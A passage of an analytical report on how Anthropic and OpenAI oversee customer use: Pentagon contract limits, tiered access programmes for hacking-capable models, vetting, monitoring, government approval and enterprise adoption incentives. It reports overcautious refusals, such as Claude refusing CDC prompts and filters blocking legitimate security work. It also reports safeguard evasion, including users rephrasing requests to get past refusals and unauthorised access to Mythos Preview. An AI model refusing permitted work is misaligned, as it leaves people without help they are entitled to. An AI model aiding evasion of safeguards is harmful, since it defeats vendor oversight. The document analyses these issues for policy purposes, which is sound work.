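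Customers sometimes ask the vendor before they act. Albergotti reports that by September 2025 Anthropic had declined requests from contractors for federal law-enforcement agencies who wanted to use its tools for tasks including surveillance of US citizens. Reviewing such requests is useful, but it mainly catches people who have read the policy and intend to obey it. Flock's word filter had the same limitation with police officers.

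A vendor also hears about refusals. In 2025 commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the agency and outside partners to fix it. Users have good reason to report a wrongful refusal, but little reason to report that a model carried out a forbidden request, because they got what they wanted. The reports a vendor receives will therefore tend to make its restrictions look too strict, whether or not they are.

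Traces on seized phones helped to expose misuse of Cellebrite's equipment, but misuse of Claude at the Pentagon would rarely leave such traces. A model that analyses records on a classified network leaves nothing on the phones or computers of the people in those records, so journalists would probably need a leak to learn of any misuse.

A vendor's own employees with security clearances, as in OpenAI's arrangement, are a better source of information. AI companies also place engineers with commercial customers, mostly to get the product working. But on a classified project, these employees would see only the work they were given access to, and might not be free to tell their company about it.

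The simplest way for a vendor to learn how a customer uses its model is to ask, but the dispute has made asking riskier. In his memorandum, Michael cited the question about the raid as one reason Anthropic had become an unacceptable threat. Whatever the employee said, an account manager at any AI company could now reasonably conclude that not asking how the Pentagon uses a model is safer.

An inspector inside the government could avoid some of these problems. Claude Gov already recorded a risk score for each prompt. The inspector, an official with a security clearance from outside the unit using the tool, could review the highest-scoring prompts and tell Anthropic only whether any had broken its terms. Anthropic would gain some assurance, and no company executive would have a say during an operation. But the Pentagon would first have to accept a limit beyond the law, which it refused to do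 in February 2026.

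## Access programmes for AI models with advanced hacking skills

Anthropic relied on two contract clauses at the Pentagon and could not see whether anyone broke them. It keeps much more control over models that are good at hacking. It chooses which customers may use the strongest functions, checks who they are and usually stores their prompts for a time to look for abuse. OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Security staff join these access programmes because the models otherwise refuse to help with part of their work.

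### Why vendors relax safeguards for some customers

A program's owner and an attacker may both ask a model to find the program's weaknesses. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a repair or a break-in. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker will also stop the owner. Filters can also block milder requests. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked after asking Anthropic's coding tool to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options.

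Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted customers, who mainly get fewer refusals. OpenAI also reduces refusals on its ordinary models for approved customers, and it reserves a few specialised hacking models for the most trusted of them.

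### From invitations to applications

OpenAI began on 5 February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that gave people more freedom once they had verified their identity. Researchers who needed still more permissive models could ask for an invitation.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April. It gave companies an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to strengthen their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In the same month, Anthropic started the Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on models that anyone could buy.

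Glasswing started with around 50 organisations. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. The company was not ready to release the model to everyone. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

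Most customers now apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. In June OpenAI launched Daybreak, a set of security products that includes Trusted Access, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The technology news site The Stack reported that OpenAI split access into two tiers in August, Blue for defence and Red for authorised attack. On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

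### A bank applies to Anthropic

A hypothetical bank has 60 security staff. Fifty watch for attacks and repair weaknesses. The other ten are a red team, who attack the bank's systems, with its permission, to find out what a criminal could do. The bank already pays for Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations.

One of the bank's account owners applies on the whole team's behalf through an online portal. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, she needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. She also enters the bank's legal name, address and registration number, and describes what the team does and how it will use Claude.

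She requests Defense Access for the fifty defenders. This covers work such as responding to incidents, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. The bank must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and replaces its API keys, the passwords that its programs use, at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

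The red team needs Red Team Access, for which the bank must supply evidence of competence:

- proof of a security programme, such as an ISO 27001 certificate or the cybersecurity section of its annual report
- the team's name, its leader and its approximate size
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance
- testers' professional certificates, public examples of their work, or a redacted test report

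If the bank counts as critical infrastructure, it must also show its listing in a sector registry. Anthropic aims to complete reviews for this tier in two weeks, but high demand has slowed them. The bank can use Defense Access while it waits.

The highest tier, Specialized Access, covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. Even a bank that runs critical infrastructure would have to show that it is authorised to test such systems and explain what it can't do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier with the US government.

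Approval takes effect only after an owner of the bank's account creates a role, attaches the tier to it and assigns the right people to it. Anthropic recommends the Red Team tier for testers, Defense Access for others who do security work, and no access for everyone else.

If Claude still refuses to analyse a piece of malware, the analyst should first ask the administrator whether access is turned on, then check that the tier covers the work. If both are in order, the bank can report the block as a mistake. Anthropic's staff gave similar advice in a support email published by Fintable (2026), an Anthropic customer. They explained how to have a block reviewed, but warned that ransomware development would stay blocked whatever the customer's status.

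### The same bank applies to OpenAI

Any employee of the bank can start an application to OpenAI, but an administrator must approve and submit it. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the bank's contact then gets an email from Persona, an identity-checking company, asking for details of the business. OpenAI also checks eligibility and suitability itself, and may ask about the bank's security skills and planned uses. It is less specific than Anthropic about what evidence it would accept.

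OpenAI then approves the bank for Blue, Red or both, and recommends that most teams start with Blue. An owner of the bank's workspace switches the tier on for chosen roles. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each user must also turn on a Daybreak toggle before making a request.

OpenAI gives new users more guidance than Anthropic on what to do first. It suggests they test their access by asking for a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw from 2025, to run only on their own machine. OpenAI has used almost the same request as an example of what its default safeguards block, so a new user's first prompt may be one that the ordinary model would refuse. This is a sensible test, because a milder request would succeed whether or not the access was on. It is also a single task with a known answer, whereas Clearview encouraged new users to aim for 100 searches.

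For the first real job, OpenAI advises the bank to choose something narrow, such as one code repository or one security alert, and to decide before work starts who will run it and who will review it. A reviewer can check every finding in one repository, but would struggle if the model had scanned the whole bank. The advice is not binding, and OpenAI does not say that it checks whether anyone follows it.

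OpenAI's support advice is long because an analyst may have the wrong workspace, model, key or toggle, or may have reached a real limit. OpenAI lists a "policy boundary" among the possible causes of a refusal, but someone who has worked through several settings may start to see every refusal as a fault to fix. OpenAI encouraged this more directly in a default message that flagged a request as a possible cybersecurity risk and added, "If this seems wrong, try rephrasing your request." Flock's users learned to get past a word filter in much the same way.

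### How the tiers compare

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Main security duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Defence, including checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Multi-factor login; keys replaced every seven days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Login that resists phishing; company-controlled devices; limits on outgoing network traffic; background checks |
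| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems | Organisations | 25 | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Defence, including checking patches | Organisations and adults applying individually | No fixed number published | For individuals, a physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks and vulnerability research | Organisations, with rare exceptions | No fixed number published | Single sign-on; approved network addresses for the newest hacking model |

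From 15 December 2026, Anthropic's first tier, Defense Access, will also require a phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

Anthropic's defensive tier includes Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for hacking. OpenAI's defensive tier, Blue, lowers refusals on several older models but keeps standard safeguards on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, unless the customer has Red. The bank's fifty defenders would get Anthropic's best model within two days if all went well, but they might need approval for offensive work to get the same freedom with OpenAI's newest models.

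Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data, for 30 days in the case of Mythos, so that it can watch for misuse. It has promised not to train new models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Customers who already have an exemption may keep that exemption for internal work. In April, Anthropic did not admit customers whose data it did not retain, and its *Cyber Use Case* form referred them to a sales representative. It is now building a system that would run automatic checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

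OpenAI treats retention separately, so joining Daybreak doesn't exempt the bank from it. The bank can request an exemption, but a Red project with one generally also needs a safety arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

Neither company lets customers freely pass on their access. The bank would need separate approval from Anthropic to test its business clients' systems. Its staff could then use Claude and hand over a finished report, but the clients could not prompt the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access lets a malicious user steer the model towards harm, while a finished patch or alert carries much less risk. OpenAI bars all outside use under Daybreak, but has a separate partner programme for companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare that want to build its models into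 their products.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It lists serving clients without approval as grounds for removal. OpenAI's published rules on losing access mostly concern individuals. Someone who turns off the required account security can lose approval and must verify their identity again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

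### Access that starts switched off

In both programmes the vendor approves the organisation, and an administrator then decides which employees get access. Someone at the bank must therefore choose to turn the access on before anyone there can use it, a safeguard Mountain View lacked with Flock's lookups.

Anthropic enforces some of the limits through its developer platform. The bank can't attach a tier to the default workspace, where ordinary projects run. Every administrator counts towards the cap of 75 or 25 users, so a bank with many administrators has a reason to reduce their number. If the bank exceeds the cap, every workspace loses access until the bank complies.

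On Anthropic's cheaper plans, access turns on automatically, and on the Team plan it applies to every user. If a company with 20 users on that plan gets Defense Access for its two security engineers, the other 18 users get it too. Anthropic limits the Team plan to the defensive tier, which reduces the danger, and tells these customers not to serve clients from the account without approval. A company that wants to give different roles different access has to move to a more expensive plan.

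OpenAI has changed what happens when programmers who send requests directly to its models don't state which tier they want. The system used to apply the highest tier available to them, according to OpenAI. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it applies standard safeguards, so programmers who forget to state a tier now get too many refusals rather than too few.

Defense Access starts switched off, but an administrator who is tired of complaints could turn it on for everyone at the bank. Anthropic sets no default cap on the number of users.

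### Sales staff, training and customers' promises

OpenAI tells customers that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak, so an account manager can't honestly promise it to close a deal. Police officers, by contrast, could get Clearview's tool before anyone had approved its use.

Account staff are still involved. At OpenAI, the account team confirms which tier a customer has, sorts out missing settings and handles corrections. In an earlier version of its instructions, Anthropic told customers with sales-managed accounts to start with their sales representative. Customers now apply through the portal, but the account team still arranges Mythos access for those with large contracts who use it through a cloud provider. On Amazon's Bedrock service, customers who want to join the programme must ask their account team about a data-retention exemption.

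Anthropic limits access on Bedrock because the service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme normally requires. Salespeople are thus the first contact for customers seeking to join with less monitoring than usual. Anthropic does not say that salespeople make the decision, and it would be safer if they didn't, because they have an interest in getting customers started.

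Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists a training course among its requirements. Anthropic invited customers to a webinar in October (Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*), and OpenAI's onboarding guide mentions "enablement" sessions without making them a condition. Anthropic accepts testers' certificates as evidence for its Red Team tier, but these show that someone can break into a system, not that they know when to distrust a model's findings. By contrast, ICE, one of the face-search users in the GAO's audit, eventually gave Clearview accounts only to trained staff.

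The vendors check some of what customers tell them. Anthropic asks for evidence that it can verify independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The name on a certificate must match the applicant's. On Anthropic's developer platform, a workspace stays inactive until its key settings meet the rules. Individual Daybreak members must register a physical security key that sends signed information about the key's model, so OpenAI does not have to rely on members to report it accurately.

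Other promises are harder to check. Anthropic asks the bank to attest that it carries out background checks and controls its testers' devices, but doesn't describe inspecting either. The most important promise is that someone authorises each test in advance. If a tester asks Claude to attack a server, the prompt probably won't show who owns the server. Anthropic could ask for the signed authorisation after a suspicious session, but by then the attack may have happened.

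### Known failures

Unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment in April 2026, soon after its limited release. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) refers to "private channels" and treats the breach as evidence that an AI system in high demand is hard to contain.

The breach exposed a gap in customer vetting. A vendor can examine a bank thoroughly without learning anything about a contractor whose staff can use the same model. Anthropic's current rules would close part of this gap. In the Red Team tier, users need company accounts on devices the organisation controls, and an outside testing firm must submit its own application. But these rules apply to customers, not to the vendor's own suppliers, where a breach may also begin.

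According to OpenAI, a technical fault affected identity checks on some individual Blue accounts, and the company removed their access, apologised and told the holders to reapply. OpenAI didn't say in its notice how many accounts were affected or whether anyone misused them. The incident shows why a vendor can't treat a completed identity check as permanent proof.

Wrongful refusals are probably the more common problem. Both companies warn approved customers that some legitimate work will still be blocked. The vendors will probably hear about these refusals, as with those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

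### Government approval of customers

From June 2026, vendors no longer decided alone who got access. That spring, the White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to Glasswing, partly because officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*.

In mid-June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that users could get round the safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Two weeks later Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The permission covered listed American companies and their foreign staff (NPR, *Trump administration partially lifts export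 ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model*). The German broadcaster DW put the number of companies and institutions at more than 100.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in the same week, after two White House offices asked it to. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

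The limits on GPT-5.6 were gone by 8 July, but the government's role remained unclear. A White House official told reporters that the administration had not given OpenAI clearance because OpenAI did not need it (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Later that month, sources told CNBC that the customer lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval in future. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, though a company whose models the government had just forced off the market might reasonably doubt that.

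Applicants also did not know what would qualify them. DW reported that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations. The administration finalised a framework for testing new models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the "trusted partner" programme as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. Publishing the framework might not have ended the confusion, because rules for testing a model don't necessarily cover which banks may use it.

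The government has a serious reason to be involved, since it worried that Chinese or Russian military intelligence services could misuse these models, and it presumably knows more about those services than Anthropic or OpenAI does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

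Secret criteria also make a rejected application harder to fix. If Anthropic rejects the bank's red team, the bank can compare its application with a published list of evidence, add what is missing and try again after seven days, but if the government rejects it for unknown reasons, nobody at the bank or the vendor knows what to change. Neil Chilson, a former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, expects companies to compete for political favour instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Stan (2026) also objects, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that the large companies have seen the testing rules while most open-source developers have not.

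Anthropic now mentions government review of applications only for Specialized Access. Its two-day target for Defense Access leaves officials little time to examine each applicant, so the government may now be less involved in ordinary cases. But officials may still influence who gets access without customers knowing.

### Whether the programmes exclude small defenders

A large bank can easily provide an annual report, a certified tester and someone to manage roles. A two-person security firm may not qualify for the Red Team tier. Unless it has a recognised accreditation, it needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Independent researchers can't apply for that tier, and normally can't apply for Daybreak Red either. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. Helton complained in April that access to Mythos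 was only for those "hand-selected by Anthropic".

The complaint is weaker now. Individuals, including bug bounty hunters, can apply to use Mythos through Defense Access. Anthropic has also put the model into its code-scanning product and is working with security companies to build it into tools that hospitals and utilities already use. In August it announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. State and local governments can apply for credits worth $100,000 each, plus training and group support, according to Hoodline (2026).

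These measures help small organisations that mostly need to find and repair flaws. They do less for a lone researcher who needs to build an exploit to convince a software company that a flaw is serious. Defense Access covers the "validation" of vulnerabilities, which may be enough in many cases, but exploit development belongs to the Red Team tier. The researcher therefore depends on Anthropic's filters to separate the two sensibly.

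The vendors' discretion over who gets access is a separate grievance. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company also considers whether an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which seems to favour well-known applicants. OpenAI has some reason for secrecy, since a criminal who knew exactly why one false identity had failed could prepare a better one. But this doesn't justify denying rejected applicants any independent review, because a reviewer bound to secrecy could examine the decision without telling the applicant how the checks work.

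### Identity and conduct

Most vetting happens before a customer gets access and mainly establishes who the customer is. The police officers who tracked their partners through Flock's cameras would have passed any identity check. A bank's red team could also include someone who attacks a former employer. Checking photo ID would make that person easier to find afterwards but would not prevent the attack.

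Both companies also monitor what customers do. OpenAI runs automatic monitors for suspicious activity, and Anthropic's programme normally includes human review of flagged sessions. This monitoring is much stronger than the Pentagon arrangement because it does not depend on the customer reporting itself. Both companies keep some safeguards on for approved members, and Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

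The log can't show whether a test is authorised or criminal, because an attack on a bank's payment server looks the same whether or not the owner has consented. It would help if the bank registered the systems it may test, so that the software could flag attempts to attack anything else. Some testers would find this a nuisance because the scope of a test can change during the work, but the administrator who already decides who has access could update the list.

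Neither company's programme guide includes the number of approved customers the company has investigated or removed for misuse. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether approved customers behave well or the vendors miss most of those who don't.

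## How AI companies train business customers and what they earn from use

Most business customers never go through the checks for hacking models. A company that buys ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise for ordinary office work signs a contract, connects its login system and starts giving employees accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their advice on what to do next, whereas Ring's coaching of the police became public only through records requests.

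### Launch emails, champions and badges

OpenAI's *Empowering and supporting your team* (2025, updated September 2026) encourages employers to start quickly, calling the first 30 days the best time to build "strong habits". It suggests activities such as hackathons, a newsletter of "ChatGPT Wins" and a weekly thread that rewards the most popular prompt. Once people are comfortable, it advises departments to move from getting help with single tasks to automating whole processes.

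OpenAI also drafts emails for employers to send to staff. Its *Communicating about ChatGPT Enterprise to your team* (2025) includes a reminder for employees who have not accepted their invitation, which warns that someone else may get their licence. The welcome message tells staff to follow their employer's policies on data and connected systems. Several templates invite staff to reply with ways ChatGPT has helped, but an employer that also wants to hear about mistakes would have to add that question.

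Both vendors rely on "champions", keen employees who promote the tool to their colleagues. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* recommends two or three in each department. OpenAI runs a network for champions and says in its onboarding slides that most members are directors or more senior. Staff may find it hard to ignore a suggestion from someone that senior.

The formal courses give more attention to checking the model's work. OpenAI (2026) offers a foundations course that covers checking responses and using AI responsibly, and a later course on building review points into a workflow. Every course ends with an assessment, and people who pass get a badge they can share on social media. OpenAI also runs webinars and in-person academies for small businesses. TechInformed reported that participants at a July workshop in California would work on tools such as proposal builders and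 assistants that answer customers' questions.

Employers decide whether any of this is compulsory. Anthropic suggests they could make access to some features depend on completing a course.

### One launch plan, step by step

OpenAI's *Example launch planner* (2025) is a checklist of 17 steps for introducing ChatGPT Enterprise. They can be sorted by their main purpose:

| Main purpose | Steps | Number |
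|---|---|---|
| Encourage use | Publish a hub with resources or sample prompts; send a welcome email; find uses with departments; find more with their executives; build a network of champions; open a channel for sharing uses; hold a showcase; hold a hackathon; check usage after about 30 days | 9 |
| Limit use | Adjust the settings for connected systems, sharing and data | 1 |
| Organise or evaluate the launch | Hold a planning meeting; assign roles; choose the first users; send a baseline survey; set up logins; issue licences and create groups; survey the impact after about 45 days | 7 |

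Some steps could go in another row, since setting up logins also blocks outsiders and a usage check might reveal a problem as well as idle accounts. But no step is devoted to teaching employees what they must not do. The closest is the welcome email, which includes a sentence about company policy.

The count does not measure effort. A bank's lawyers might spend weeks on the data settings, while an administrator can open a chat channel in a minute. OpenAI also covers limits at length in a separate quickstart for administrators, which explains how to restrict features by role, keep compliance logs and cap spending.

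According to the quickstart, automatic account creation may already be on in a new workspace. This default favours growth because anyone who signs in with a company email address can then get a full paid seat. OpenAI tells administrators to review the setting before they apply the company's domain.

Anthropic's *Deployment, Configuration, and Adoption Playbook* gives customers six numerical targets. It recommends that 70 per cent of licence holders use Claude each week, and that users send at least 25 messages a week. The other four targets cover the use of particular features, time saved, satisfaction and the number of tasks Claude helps with. None of the six measures how often Claude was wrong or whether anyone checked its work.

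Twenty-five messages a week is only five per working day, and an employee can reach that number without doing anything useful. Anthropic does advise customers to switch later from counting activity to measuring business results.

Another Anthropic course, *Deploying Claude Enterprise with Confidence*, covers limits in much more detail. In its workbook, a fictional company called Pluto wants every business unit to use Claude in its daily work by the end of the quarter, "without a single security escalation" from its payments unit. The administrator names an owner for each decision about access, governance, spending and records. If Claude will be able to change data in a connected system, a risk owner must approve the connection and decide whether Claude has to ask permission each time. The twelfth of the 13 lessons returns to weekly use as a goal.

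### What an account earns when use doubles

AI companies can charge businesses a fixed fee for each user, which is called per-seat pricing. With usage-based pricing, the customer pays for each token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. A customer can also commit to a minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees whose yearly use is worth $480,000 at list price and costs the vendor $200,000 to process. All the figures here are invented:

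| Contract | Revenue now | Revenue if use doubles | Left after processing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats at $40 a month | $480,000 | $480,000 | Falls from $280,000 to $80,000 |
| Pay per token | $480,000 | $960,000 | Rises from $280,000 to $560,000 |
| $600,000 minimum, tokens 20% cheaper | $600,000 | $768,000 | Falls from $400,000 to $368,000 |

When the customer pays per token, doubling use doubles what the vendor keeps. When it pays per seat, extra use only adds to the vendor's costs. Under the minimum-spend contract, doubling use slightly reduces what the vendor keeps, because the customer was already paying for tokens it didn't use. But if its use stayed low, that customer would probably ask for a smaller commitment at renewal, and a company with idle seats would cut them. The vendor therefore wants regular use under any of these contracts, and heavy use mainly when it charges by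 the token.

Anthropic earned about 80 per cent of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 from businesses that pay by use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of these businesses can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and owes much of it however little its customers use. It has therefore been steering businesses towards non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with minimum spends.

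Much of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, which normally means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and together they accounted for 74 per cent of revenue. They paid about $2.2 million on average, so persuading one of them to use Claude 10 per cent more could bring in about $220,000 a year.

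Even so, Anthropic teaches customers how to spend less. The rollout workbook outlines a note advising employees to ask for short answers when those will do, attach only the files a task needs, and save the highest effort setting for work that requires it. On usage-based plans, an administrator's spend limits start at $0. This advice costs Anthropic some revenue now but may prevent a bill that drives the customer away. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were realizing how much they spent on Claude (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). In the same article, Sam Altman calls worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

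### Staff pay and targets

Very little is public about how OpenAI and Anthropic reward the staff who work with business customers. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude Enterprise* says that the company's customer-success team wrote its launch guides, but does not say whether the team's pay depends on renewals or growth in use. It is also unclear whether salespeople at either company lose commission when a customer breaks the usage policy.

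The targets in Anthropic's playbook are weak evidence that its employees are rewarded for increasing customers' use. Having 70 per cent of seats active can help a customer-success manager at a renewal meeting, even if the manager has no bonus tied to the figure. Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company has a clear reason to want more use, but individual employees may have quite different incentives.

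### Engineers who build the customer's system

Some customers have the vendor's own engineers build their systems. In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls, with more than $4 billion in initial investment. It agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. By July a second purchase was due to bring the total to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

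According to OpenAI (2026), a typical project begins with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers help choose a few workflows. The engineers then work inside the organisation to build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. OpenAI's security-cleared staff at the Pentagon also work alongside a customer, but under a very different contract.

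A week before OpenAI, Anthropic announced a similar venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. The venture serves mid-sized companies, and Anthropic's engineers help find uses for Claude and build custom software, according to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026). At the largest companies, consultancies such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC lead the work, TechInformed reports.

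The customer still has to follow the vendor's usage policy, and the vendor's engineers have to work within the customer's controls. OpenAI's launch announcement does not explain who makes the decision when an engineer thinks a proposed workflow breaks the policy. A vendor's engineer probably knows the policy better than a consultant does, but both want to finish the project.

Engineers visiting an insurer might build a screen for claims handlers on which Claude recommends rejecting a claim, and the handler can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree. Tired handlers will tend to agree, although Anthropic's policy requires a meaningful review. The engineers could instead show the evidence first and have handlers record their own view before they see Claude's. Whichever version they choose, new staff will learn it as the normal way to handle a claim, and the insurer would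 have to pay for new software and retraining to change it.

The design may also spread to other companies. OpenAI expects its Deployment Company to "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take them to more organisations. This could spread careful review steps or careless ones, depending largely on whether "effective" includes catching the model's errors or only processing more claims.

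Some of the companies that recommend these engineers also profit from them. The Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so a private-equity firm may have a stake both in the engineers' employer and in the company deciding whether to hire them. Bain & Company (2026) also took a stake in the Deployment Company, and Bain's private-equity clients get priority access to joint projects. A firm that owns the customer has some reason to be careful, because it would lose more than a consultancy if the project failed.

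### Employers that ranked staff by AI use

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by how many tokens they used. Together they used more than 60 trillion in 30 days, according to Allwork.Space (2026). The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* estimates that this would have cost about $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or more than $10,000 per worker, though Meta presumably pays much less.

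The employee took the leaderboard down in April 2026 after reporters learned of it. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it had not asked the employee to do so. But in 2025 Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, so workers had reason to think their use of AI mattered.

Amazon closed an internal leaderboard after employees set AI agents to work on useless tasks to climb it, according to Fortune (2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The company had assured employees that token use would not count in their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then introduced a cap.

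Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defends heavy use. He said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and became "5x to 10x more productive", according to Fortune (2026). That may be true of an excellent engineer, but it is poor evidence for ranking everyone by tokens, because someone who runs an agent all night for no purpose can rank just as high on the leaderboard.

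The evidence on the quality of the work is thin. One developer told The Pragmatic Engineer that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some outages at Meta. Employees at the top of the leaderboard reportedly produced throwaway work, which colleagues could see from the prompts. These are insiders' impressions, and nobody has published a comparison of outages before and after the ranking began.

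Axios reports that Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40 per cent had cut costs by less than 10 per cent with AI. The finding concerns savings rather than quality or safety, and Bain could win business if disappointed companies decide they need help with deployment.

The rankings came from the employers and their staff. Both employers are unusual customers because they also develop AI models. Still, an employer that turned Anthropic's target of 25 messages a week into a quota for each employee could expect similar behaviour. SHRM, a professional body for human-resources staff, sees the episode as a warning about badly designed performance metrics.

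### Employers' own rules and account bans

Some AI products let employers add their own rules. OpenAI's Workspace Policy feature lets a company show employees its AI policy before they start using ChatGPT. Anthropic lets administrators write instructions that Claude receives in every conversation, including review steps and anything off limits. These instructions may work better than a notice that employees can click past, though Claude can still misapply them. The employer has to write the rules for both features, and a company that copies only the vendor's launch emails will have little guidance to give its staff.

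Vendors also have commercial reasons to discourage misuse. Customers who can leave at short notice may do so after a scandal. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, more than a hundred worried businesses contacted the company. But suspending a large customer is expensive. Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about 5 per cent each.

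Anthropic's published figures can't show whether this makes it lenient. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million of the previous six months. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The jump in 2026 could reflect more users, better detection or a wave of fake accounts.

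Anthropic still does not separate businesses from individuals in its totals for banned accounts. If it had banned one account for each of the 11,900 customers that pay it $100,000 or more, those accounts would make up about 0.1 per cent of the bans in the first half of 2026. It would be more useful to know how many organisations Anthropic warned, restricted or suspended, and how many of those had an account manager.

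## What experiments and field studies show about training and sales contact

The cases in policing and AI can't show how much a vendor's training and sales contact change what users do. Most became public through leaks, lawsuits or records requests, so failures are over-represented. They also lack a comparison, so nobody knows how many searches New York's officers would have run if Clearview had sent them a neutral manual instead of tips on searching more.

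### What a fair test would look like

Suppose 60 police departments buy the same face-search tool, with the same policy and default settings. Researchers pick 30 at random to get the vendor's usual training, and the other 30 get an equally long course that is mostly about wrong matches. Randomising departments is better than randomising officers, because officers in the same station will share what they learned. The researchers then count unauthorised searches, plant false matches, and see how many officers pursue them. They repeat the test a year later.

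No published study of a police tool seems to come close to this. The Manchester trial of Draft One randomly assigned which officers had the software, but did not vary how they were taught to use it. The GAO's audit examined federal agents' lack of training but did not measure mistakes.

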